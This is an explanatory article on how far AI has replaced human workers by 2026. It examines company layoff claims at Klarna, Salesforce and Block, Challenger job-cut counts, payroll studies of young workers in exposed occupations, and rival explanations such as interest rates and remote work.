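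Ivanova describes two older failures that often appear in articles about AI replacing staff. Air Canada had to pay a customer $880 after its chatbot invented a refund policy, and McDonald's gave up an automated drive-through system that once took an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets. Both systems were already in use before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither is much of a guide to what agents can do in 2026.

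### Who writes the code, and who keeps the job

AI has taken over more of the central task in programming than in customer service, especially at the companies that build the models. In October 2025 Amodei said that Claude was writing about 90% of the code for most teams at Anthropic. He said the company still needed as many engineers as before, and might need more, because each could now get more done. Its engineers now spend more of their time deciding what agents should build and checking the results. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce to about 8,000 by the end of the year, with engineers among the new staff.

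The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much of an engineer's job it does. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of an engineer's week and AI does nine-tenths of it. That frees 27% of the week, which could raise output by at most 37%, and by less after accounting for the time the engineer spends checking the AI's code.

Salesforce provides a similar comparison. Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, helped the company finish a 231-day software migration in 13 days, almost 18 times as fast. Yet Benioff put the overall gain in engineers' productivity at 30%. Migrations suit an agent because the old system shows exactly what the new one should do, while most engineering work has no such example to copy.

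Benioff used the 30% figure to explain why Salesforce would not add software engineers the following year. He had made almost the same announcement in December 2024, with the same percentage, but credited Salesforce's own AI tools. The repetition suggests that the number is a rough impression, or at least not a measurement of what Claude Code added.

Salesforce, which had not been adding engineers, dismissed some in August 2026. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*, reports that software and technical-support engineers made up much of the list of job cuts. The company's notices to state officials do not mention AI. In the Washington notice, which covers 59 of the jobs, Salesforce rules out relocation and outsourcing as causes. But the whole round was less than 0.2% of a workforce of roughly 80,000, and companies of that size often make such small cuts for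 ordinary reasons.

Anthropic wanted more engineers and Salesforce did not, even though both can use the same coding agent. The difference is probably due to demand. AI companies have had far more work than their staff could do, whereas Salesforce had just had six quarters of revenue growth below 10%.

### Block and the other large cuts of 2026

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, tied a much deeper cut to AI. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. He said AI tools had changed what it takes to build and run a company. Block's share price jumped on the news. Dorsey predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

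Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, before the pandemic. Even after the cut it had about 50% more, so the cut may have corrected earlier over-hiring as much as it reflected what AI could do. Dorsey's explanation also covered the company as a whole and did not identify which work, equivalent to 4,000 jobs, AI had already taken over. Klarna and Salesforce had at least tried to identify such work in customer service.

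CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, lists Snap and Atlassian with Block among the technology companies that blamed AI for large job cuts during the year. The companies did not all mean the same thing. When Atlassian, an Australian software company, cut about a tenth of its staff in March, it said the savings would help pay for investment in AI. Cuts made to fund AI are a result of the technology, but they don't necessarily mean that AI can do the work of the people who lost their jobs.

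### Counting the job cuts that employers blame on AI

The most widely quoted figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work. It adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 cuts in November, 28% of the month's total. From January to November they named it for 142,393 cuts, 21% of the total for those months and 160% more than in the same period of 2025. The same publication's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) covers January to July, which leaves 8,688 cuts for August to October.

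| Period in 2026 | Announced cuts | Employers named AI | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to July | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The AI figure was 1,265 in October and more than sixteen times that in November. The count jumps because a few big employers can dominate it, not because AI suddenly got that much better at replacing people.

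Procter & Gamble, the maker of Pampers and Gillette razors, was one of them in November. It plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports 16,807 job cuts in the consumer products industry that month and 15,790 in Ohio, Procter & Gamble's home state. This plan probably accounts for most of both totals. The cuts will be spread over about four years, and the company could make some of them by not replacing people who leave. Product supply involves making and shipping goods, so factory machinery may account for more of the planned cuts than LLMs do.

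The insurer Allstate, which also named AI as a factor in its job cuts, employs many more people in the kind of office work that LLMs can do. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the count, thinks the change in who is citing AI matters more than the total. Technology companies made most of the earlier announcements, and because they often sell AI, they have more to gain from advertising it than consumer goods makers and insurers do.

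Total announced job cuts fell by 41%, from 1,170,821 in the first 11 months of 2025 to 692,510 in the same months of 2026. A drop in government cuts explains more than half of the fall, so the total is a poor guide to how much damage AI is doing. Government cuts fell by 92%, from nearly 300,000 to 23,794. Outside government, announced cuts fell by roughly a quarter. Employers were announcing fewer cuts but blaming AI for a larger share of them.

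The count relies on the reasons employers give for planned job cuts. Nobody has checked whether AI was the cause, and some of the cuts may never happen. The count also misses companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave, as Klarna has since 2023. A company can lose a fifth of its staff this way in a year without announcing any layoffs. The number of jobs that AI has replaced could therefore be lower or higher than 142,393.

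### How to tell substitution from ordinary cost-cutting

If AI has taken over the work of people who left, the firm should be able to name that work and show that it still gets done. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that AI projects fail when firms begin by asking what they can automate instead of which problem they need to solve. The article adds that if a firm can't name the work its plan redesigns, the plan "looks a lot like plain cost cutting". By this standard, Salesforce's account of its support cuts is fairly convincing, and much more so than Block's announcement, because Salesforce reported how many conversations AI handled and how many it resolved.

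The kinds of jobs a company cuts also help show whether AI replaced the workers. An AI that answers customers' questions could explain a cut in support agents, but not the loss of the vice-president for sustainability's job, which was on Salesforce's list in August. The workload matters too, because a firm whose sales fall needs fewer people with or without AI. Klarna's revenue doubled while its headcount halved, so falling sales don't explain its smaller workforce. Even then, outsiders need to know whether contractors took over the work. If a firm cuts 500 employees and pays an outside supplier for 400 workers, AI has replaced at most about 100 people.

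Firms also cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. Commonwealth Bank seems to have done something close to this, based on a few weeks' results. These are real job losses that result from AI, but they show what executives believe about the technology rather than what it can do. If the executives are wrong, the firm will have to hire again or let its service get worse.

Bosses can gain from attributing job cuts to AI. "We have become more efficient" pleases investors more than "we hired too many people" or "sales are weak", and Block's share price shows how large the reward can be. But bosses may also be tempted to play down AI's role, because replacing people with software can anger staff, customers and politicians. The lack of any mention of AI in Salesforce's official notices therefore doesn't prove that it played no part.

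To show whether AI replaced workers, a firm could introduce it in some teams before others and publish how staffing changed in each. The company in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study introduced its support tool in stages, but companies announcing layoffs have had little reason to make and publish such a comparison.

### Do employers regret replacing people?

Surveys in which employers regret replacing staff with AI have become popular, but few are good evidence. Puri (2026), in *Companies Replaced Workers With AI*, reports that 75% of organisations that replaced staff with AI found that it cost more than it saved. His source is "new industry data reported by ZDNET", a technology news site. Readers cannot judge the figure without knowing who ran the survey, how many firms answered and what they counted as a cost, so it should not count as evidence.

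Another common figure, that 55% of employers regret AI layoffs, goes back at least to a 2025 survey of a little over 1,000 senior executives by Orgvue, a company that sells workforce-planning software. In the survey, 39% said that their organisation had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of that group, roughly 200 people, admitted to wrong decisions about the redundancies. A wrong decision could also mean choosing the wrong employees or moving too fast, so the result does not show that AI failed to do the work. Orgvue also has an interest in the result, because its software is meant to prevent such mistakes.

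IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 2025, a larger sample with a clearer origin. According to Ivanova, they said that only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return, and that 16% had spread across the whole company. Nearly two-thirds said fear of falling behind had led them to invest in some technologies before they understood the benefits. But the survey covered AI projects of every kind, most of which were probably never meant to replace anyone. It supports the view that firms often adopt AI too hastily, but does not measure how often they regret the layoffs.

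### Why some deployments lasted

In the deployments that lasted, AI took over enquiries that were easy to separate from the rest, and people remained available for the others. Klarna still paid for a few thousand human agents more than a year after it launched its chatbot, and Salesforce kept about 5,000 support staff. In 2025, Klarna corrected the quality of the human service behind the chatbot, which had declined because the company chose suppliers mainly on cost.

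Klarna and Salesforce could also reduce staffing gradually as the work disappeared. Klarna could buy fewer hours from its suppliers, and Salesforce could leave posts empty or move people to other departments. If the AI had performed poorly, they could have slowed down without admitting a mistake. Commonwealth Bank, by contrast, dismissed specific employees within weeks, before it knew whether the fall in calls would last.

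The bank's staff also had a union that could take the case to a tribunal and produce evidence about overtime and call volumes. Klarna's outsourced agents worked for other companies, often in other countries, and had no similar way to challenge the claim that a chatbot had replaced 700 of them. So whether a firm reverses a cut depends partly on who can object to it, and some cuts may have lasted even though service got worse.

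These cases are few, and they became known because companies boasted about them or newspapers reported them as embarrassments. Reversals attract more attention than quiet successes. Klarna's trial of two freelance agents made headlines around the world, but there was much less coverage when its chatbot's workload grew from the equivalent of 700 agents to 853. An insurer that lets AI handle simple claims and hires 50 fewer clerks over three years may never appear in the news.

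## Has AI replaced workers on a scale that employment data can show?

US payroll records and surveys that ask people whether they have a job show no general loss of jobs so far. They do suggest that young people are finding it harder to get into the occupations most exposed to AI, though economists disagree about whether AI is the reason. Economists look for AI's effects in these sources because counts of announced layoffs miss reductions in hiring, such as an insurer taking on 50 fewer clerks.

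### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. The study examines whether AI is affecting young workers first. It uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million people in the United States. The main sample follows a fixed set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month.

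The researchers used GPT-4's exposure ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* to sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. They then compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. ADP's data don't show which firms use AI, so the study compares occupations where an LLM could save a lot of time with those where it could not.

Across all ages, the differences are small. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If young people's employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, it would have reached 110% of its starting level instead of 89%. The shortfall is

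1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%.

The gap was 15% by the same measure in July 2025, so it has widened. Nothing similar has happened to experienced workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths.

Employment in an age group can fall because more people leave their jobs or because fewer people start. Most of the change here seems to come from hiring, which fell further for young people in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. Young workers also left jobs less often than in 2022, and this rate fell at least as much in the highly exposed occupations. If firms had been dismissing juniors and giving their work to AI, departures should have become more common. Workers keep ageing out of the group, so a firm that hires fewer young people can end up with far fewer 24-year-olds without dismissing anyone.

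Other data are less clear about this. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Census Bureau records and finds no common pattern in them in how employers adjusted. One difficulty is that someone who starts and leaves a job in the same quarter counts as both a hire and an exit, though employment is unchanged. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found tentative signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

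### Where the gap is concentrated

The decline is steepest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over the task (automation) or works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues included both kinds of use, along with total use, in one statistical comparison. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that were one standard deviation higher on automation. Collaborative use and total use had no significant link to employment growth in this age group. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more collaborative use.

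This is the study's best evidence that AI itself plays a part, because it is hard to see why high interest rates or poor schooling would harm young people mainly in occupations where people hand tasks to Claude. It is still a correlation, and it is based on one company's users.

One possible reason for the age difference is that AI is better at codified knowledge, the kind people learn from textbooks and manuals, than at tacit knowledge. A new accounting graduate has plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees.

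The pattern extends beyond software. Removing all computer occupations hardly changed the estimate for young workers, and removing technology firms made it only slightly smaller. The decline varies by region. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21% in the West and 7% in the South, and by about 19% in the states that use Claude most relative to their workforce. AI use may explain the fall in those states, but they also tend to have more of the technology and professional firms that cut back after the pandemic.

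### Does the 19% apply to the whole country?

The 19% gap describes ADP's clients, and national data suggest a smaller gap nationwide. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, employment of the youngest workers grew 2.2 percentage points less from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. That difference is within the margin of error. In the ADP sample, the gap over a similar period was 13.2 points.

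The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. In education, health and public administration, young people's employment grew much faster in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones according to the survey, but slightly slower according to ADP. Part of this discrepancy may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers to represent the population.

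ADP's clients in the sample are also larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. If smaller firms outside the sample hired some of the young people these clients turned away, the study would leave out those hires. The evidence for a large gap is therefore fairly good for white-collar industries but weak for the economy as a whole.

The size of the estimate also depends on the method. Earlier versions of the study emphasised a comparison within firms, which removes the effect of a whole company growing or shrinking. This comparison gave a decline of 13% and later 16%. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revision, reports that such estimates still show a decline but have become more sensitive to how they are calculated. The revised study emphasises the simple comparison instead.

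### Are more graduates unemployed?

If firms are hiring fewer young people for exposed work, more graduates might be out of work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree and who were no longer studying. They focused on June, July and August 2026 because a new class of graduates looks for work in summer, when unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

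They compared that summer with the four before it. They also checked whether unemployment had risen more for recent graduates than for older graduates or for young people without degrees, in case the whole job market had changed. They found no significant increase in any of these comparisons.

The official unemployment rate counts jobless people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu built a broader rate that includes graduates who want a job but aren't looking. Including these "sidelined" graduates raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the broader rate showed no significant increase in 2026 either.

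SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that since 2022 unemployment among workers of all ages had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

These results are compatible with the ADP study, because employment in a set of occupations can fall without unemployment rising. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others. If ten who would have become programmers or analysts work in hospitals and shops instead, the numbers become 90 and 110. By the measure in the ADP study, the exposed group is 18% behind the other group, but everyone still has a job.

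Part of the 19% gap may have arisen this way. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. But employment of people aged 35 to 40 grew by 11% over the same period, so younger workers still fell behind older ones.

Unemployment figures also miss graduates who settle for worse jobs or stay at university. A graduate who wanted to be a data analyst but works in a café counts as employed, and one who starts a master's degree leaves Fairlie and Wu's sample. Irene Chang, an engineering graduate interviewed in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (Gaines, 2026), had sent about 450 applications over nearly a year without getting an offer. If she took a job outside her field, she would no longer count as unemployed.

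The survey also has few respondents in each age and education group, so it could miss a modest increase. Fairlie and Wu's results are good evidence against a jump in graduate unemployment by the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence about whether graduates got the kind of work they had trained for.

### Denmark: employers with and without AI

Unlike ADP's data, Danish data can show whether young people's employment fell at the firms that adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey of 25,000 workers to official records of earnings, hours and occupations up to December 2024. They compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after chatbots arrived, and did the same for workplaces.

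They found no effect on earnings, hours or hourly wages, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was also true of daily chatbot users and of people who reported large time savings. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect.

Denmark has had a similar decline in early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI. But workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots neither hired fewer young people nor lost more of them than other workplaces did. If chatbots had replaced junior workers, the decline should have been larger at the workplaces that encouraged their use.

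This is probably the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline, but it has gaps. Where Danish employers offered no support, about 40% of workers had used chatbots anyway, so chatbot use differed less between the two groups of workplaces than their policies did. A firm may also stop hiring juniors before it adopts AI, because it expects AI to replace them. And a firm without AI could lose customers to one that has it, which would reduce employment at the firm without AI. Above all, the records end in December 2024, before most firms had access to capable agents.

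The Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely to change occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. They were too few to affect the average, and people who take up new tools may be more ambitious anyway, but the result suggests that AI can also help people into jobs.

### Interest rates, the hiring boom and remote work

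ChatGPT's effect on employment is hard to isolate because other economic changes happened around the same time. The US central bank had begun raising interest rates eight months before ChatGPT was released, technology companies were ending a hiring boom, and millions of people had started working from home. Each of these changes could have reduced the hiring of young graduates, who are also concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI.

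Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows how many percentage points employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026.

| Differences between occupations taken into account | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
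| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates were a plausible alternative explanation because of their timing. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, describes research by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Bloomberg Law's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain's Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026) reports that in Britain, too, vacancies in exposed roles were already falling before ChatGPT, fell further afterwards, and have risen since the summer of 2024.

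The decline began before the product existed, so the product can't have caused the first part of it. But interest rates don't explain the rest well. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, tend to be among the least exposed to AI. Accounting for rates barely changes the estimate for firms observed since 2018, and lowers it by only about two points for firms observed since 2021. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt office work.

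The end of the hiring boom explains more of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom, returning the two groups to about where they had started by November 2022, and the other 17 came later. If firms had just been correcting over-hiring, the decline should have stopped near the old level, but it continued for more than three years. A correction can overshoot, but one lasting that long would be unusual.

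Remote work could harm young people because new employees are hard to train at a distance. The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment* reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York considers remote work a major cause of the rise in young graduates' unemployment. The Harvard economist David Deming also favours this explanation. He said that junior hiring seemed to start falling about six months before ChatGPT's release.

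Researchers disagree about whether remote work explains the changes in employment that have been linked to AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as ADP's records allowed, and found that exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. They also found a gap in occupations that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher where remote work was more available.

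The two causes may also be connected, since firms that moved to remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. Employers can often give an LLM the work that a junior employee can do from home on a computer.

Adjusting for education weakens the link with AI more than adjusting for any of these. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap roughly halved among firms observed since 2018 and fell by more than two-thirds among those observed since 2021, where it was no longer statistically significant. If AI is replacing the knowledge that people acquire at university, this adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. But if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, or employers lost interest in graduates for some other reason, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth.

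The effects of AI are hard to separate from those of problems with university education, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the occupations in the fifth least exposed to AI. But among occupations where few people have degrees, young workers up to the age of 30 also fell behind in the exposed jobs, which problems with university education can't explain.

A general shortage of job openings could also matter. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that US employers hired 5.4 million people in September, equal to 3.4% of employment, and laid off 1.6 million, or 1%. When hiring is low and layoffs are few, people who already have jobs are quite safe, but those looking for a first job struggle, with or without AI. That would explain why young workers do worse than older ones, but not by itself why they do worse in exposed occupations.

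So interest rates look like the weakest of the rival explanations for what has happened since 2023. Either remote work or changes in education could still plausibly explain a good part of the gap.

### What has happened to pay?

If employers need fewer people for work exposed to AI, they might also pay the remaining workers less. The evidence on pay is more limited than the evidence on employment, and it is mixed.

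In the ADP data, pay has hardly diverged between more and less exposed occupations. Inflation-adjusted base pay for people who stayed at the same firm grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations, but this was true at every age. Young new hires' starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure. However, base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which make up a large part of earnings in some of the most exposed occupations.

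*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* found that average monthly earnings of new hires who reached stable employment grew by about 1% for young people in exposed jobs and about 5% for other young people, a gap of 3.7 percentage points with a standard error of 1.7. The paper cautions that the estimate is imprecise and covers only people who were hired. If firms now hire only the strongest applicants, average starting pay may hold up even though each applicant would have been offered more in the past.

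Pay could also stay the same while AI changes what firms need. Employers seldom cut wages and tend to hire fewer people instead, at least for a few years. Autor and Thompson's work on expertise also suggests that wage gains where AI removes simple tasks could roughly cancel out losses where it removes expert ones.

### Signs of wider effects in autumn 2026

In late October 2026, several analyses suggested that AI's effects were spreading beyond young workers and the technology sector. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that drew on two of them. The financial researcher Eric Basmajian calculated that productivity growth in the three industries that use AI most (information, professional services and finance) had risen from a trend of 2.2% to 5.0% since 2022. He thought AI had so far affected only about 15% of jobs.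 Economists at Goldman Sachs found that, outside the technology sector, unemployment had tended to rise more in industries more exposed to AI, including finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

The Financial Times warned that productivity, which is output divided by labour, rises both when a firm produces more with the same staff and when it produces the same with fewer people. It also warned that the figures cover only the United States and start in 2022, when information and technology companies had more staff than they would soon want. The layoffs that followed would have raised measured productivity even without AI.

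Goldman Sachs has since repeated its finding with newer data. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that industries with wider AI adoption have had weaker job growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment, and that the bank considers the link statistically significant. The bank sees losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. LLMs do well on tests of this kind of work, which makes the pattern more convincing. But comparing industries has the same weakness as comparing occupations, because the industries that use AI most also differ from others in their pandemic hiring and amount of remote work.

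An earlier Goldman Sachs study, from August, examined more than 800 occupations. According to City AM's *Goldman*, it found the most pressure on entry-level staff and a small effect on the labour market overall. Both findings agree with the ADP study. In October the bank also looked at people who lose exposed jobs. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they take about five weeks longer to find a new job and that workers aged 35 and over are the worst affected. Older workers may therefore be less likely to lose a job to AI but worse off if they do.

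Official counts by occupation are mixed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has identified 18 occupations as exposed to AI, with about 10 million jobs in total. The Daily Herald reports that employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. One of the 18, medical secretaries and assistants, is growing fast because health care is growing. Employment in the other 17 fell by 1.6%, its second annual decline in a row.

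The labour economist Gad Levanon used the same kind of data to check the exposure scores. Clerical and sales jobs had declined sharply, but many professional and managerial jobs with equal or higher scores had grown faster than before. Employment growth was positively correlated (+0.28) with one of the two most widely used exposure rankings. Clerical jobs were also shrinking long before LLMs, so their decline may partly continue an older trend. The results fit the idea that jobs whose tasks are hard to separate, such as an accountant's, hold up better than jobs such as a clerk's.

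Evidence that AI has replaced workers is even weaker outside the United States. Australia's employment department, DEWR, found no sign of major change due to AI. Unemployment there was 4.2% in February 2026, lower than at any time in the decade before the pandemic.

### What workers and executives report

In a YouGov survey, about 3% of US workers said they had lost a job because of AI. If that were true of the roughly 160 million people on American payrolls, nearly 5 million jobs would have been lost. That is more than 20 times the 208,000 layoffs that employers have attributed to AI since May 2023, by Goldman Sachs's count.

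Employers' announcements miss many cases, but the survey figure of 3% is also hard to interpret. Workers who lose a job often don't know the real reason, and a few careless answers can make up much of such a small total. Some respondents may also be counting the loss of a freelance contract or a second job. On the other hand, applicants rejected because a firm had decided to use AI instead would probably never find out, so the survey would miss them.

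Executives report much smaller effects. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 of them, and about nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to employment at their firm over the previous three years. As many said the same about productivity. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, whereas employees expected it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives know more about their firms' plans, but those plans can change, as they did at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank.

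### How large an effect could the national figures hide?

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.1% in October. Amodei warned in 2025 of a rate of 10% to 20%. With a labour force of roughly 170 million, 10% unemployment would mean about 10 million more people out of work than in November 2026, an increase that would be visible in the data despite any statistical problems.

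The low unemployment rate does make the job market look stronger than it is. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month, when analysts had expected a rise of about 90,000. Unemployment fell anyway because people stopped working or looking for work, and the labour force has shrunk by a million in a year. If all of them had stayed and become unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6%. AI is unlikely to be the main reason they left, since the population is ageing and very few immigrants are arriving. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that, with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising.

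Published estimates of AI's effect are too small to show up in figures like these. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) put the net loss at about 16,000 jobs a month over the year to April, which had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. By June the bank's estimate was 11,000 a month. Even the higher figure amounts to about 190,000 jobs a year, or little more than 0.1% of employment. Ordinary revisions to the data can be larger than the estimated monthly loss. The November report, for example, lowered the job growth of the previous two months by 78,000. Building data centres has also created work. Goldman Sachs estimates that the kinds of construction involved employ 319,000 more people than if they had followed the industry's trend since 2022.

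The ADP study can be used to calculate a rough upper limit on the number of jobs young workers have lost to AI. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022, so young people in those occupations were at most 5.7% of all employees. Their employment fell 21 percentage points behind that of young people in other occupations, which amounts to at most 1.2% of total employment over three and a half years. For the whole country, that would be just under 2 million jobs. The true number is probably much lower, because the gap is smaller in national surveys, AI may not have caused all of it, and many of these young people found other work.

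Productivity figures could hide a similar effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate near the bottom of its range over the past two years. If Basmajian is right that AI has affected about 15% of jobs, and productivity growth in those jobs has risen by 2.8 percentage points, the national rate would be about 0.4 points higher than without AI. A difference of that size would matter a great deal if it lasted, but productivity growth often varies by more from one year to the next. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that AI's effect on productivity has been small and that the recent improvement probably has causes older than generative AI.

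Labour's share of income has changed more noticeably. International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share would be expected to fall if machines were replacing people, but very large profits at companies that sell chips and computing power, like those made during the AI boom, would also lower it, even if AI had not replaced a single worker. The share had also been declining for decades before ChatGPT.

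All these limits apply to net losses. If people displaced by AI soon found other work, total employment and unemployment would hardly change, however many were displaced. Employers hire more than 5 million people in a typical month, so the job market could absorb many displaced workers without a noticeable change in these totals. A large wave of dismissals would still show up in claims for unemployment benefit, whose four-week average in early November was 195,000 a week, the lowest on record. Jobs that firms leave unfilled produce no such claims, and the people who would have taken them may not be counted in any statistic as having lost out.

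## Could AI come to replace human labour in general?

Employers have used AI most in customer service and programming, where most of the work happens at a computer. To replace human labour in general, AI would also have to nurse patients, fit pipes and drive trucks. Even if it could do all this work, people might keep some of it because machines were more valuable in other uses, or because customers preferred to have a person do it.

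### Work at a computer and work that needs a body

The share of work that needs a body depends on how it is measured. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) collects several measures for the United States. In a 2023 government survey of job requirements, 29.6% of workers needed to use their feet or legs, and 34% did not use a keyboard. Manual occupations made up 44% of employment but 30% of earnings. At the height of the Covid-19 pandemic, 60% of workers could work from home.

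These figures suggest that between 55% and 70% of US workers have jobs that mostly don't require physical work, and that these jobs account for about 70% of all pay. Some of them still require a person to be present. Kording, a computer scientist, and Marinescu, an economist, count surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching as physical work, even though the skill involved is largely mental. Teachers could work from home during the pandemic, for example, but pupils in US school districts that taught online did significantly worse.

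### What robots can do in 2026

Exposure scores for LLMs are of little use for assessing physical work, so Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, built a similar score for robots. They listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and crossing rough ground. A language model rated how closely each related to the 52 human abilities in the O*NET database, and the researchers combined these ratings into scores for 774 occupations. Pile-driver operators, sewing machine operators and truck drivers scored near the top, and telemarketers and university language teachers near the bottom. Exposure to robots is generally highest in low-paid jobs with few educational requirements, though airline pilots also score highly. Exposure to LLMs tends to be highest in better-paid office work, so the two technologies together could affect most of the labour market.

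The robot scores are an upper limit. They show where robots could matter if they became as versatile as their developers hope, and do not account for cost, safety or what today's machines can do. In October 2026 Sartor and colleagues wrote that humanoid robots had yet to show they could do useful work with their hands.

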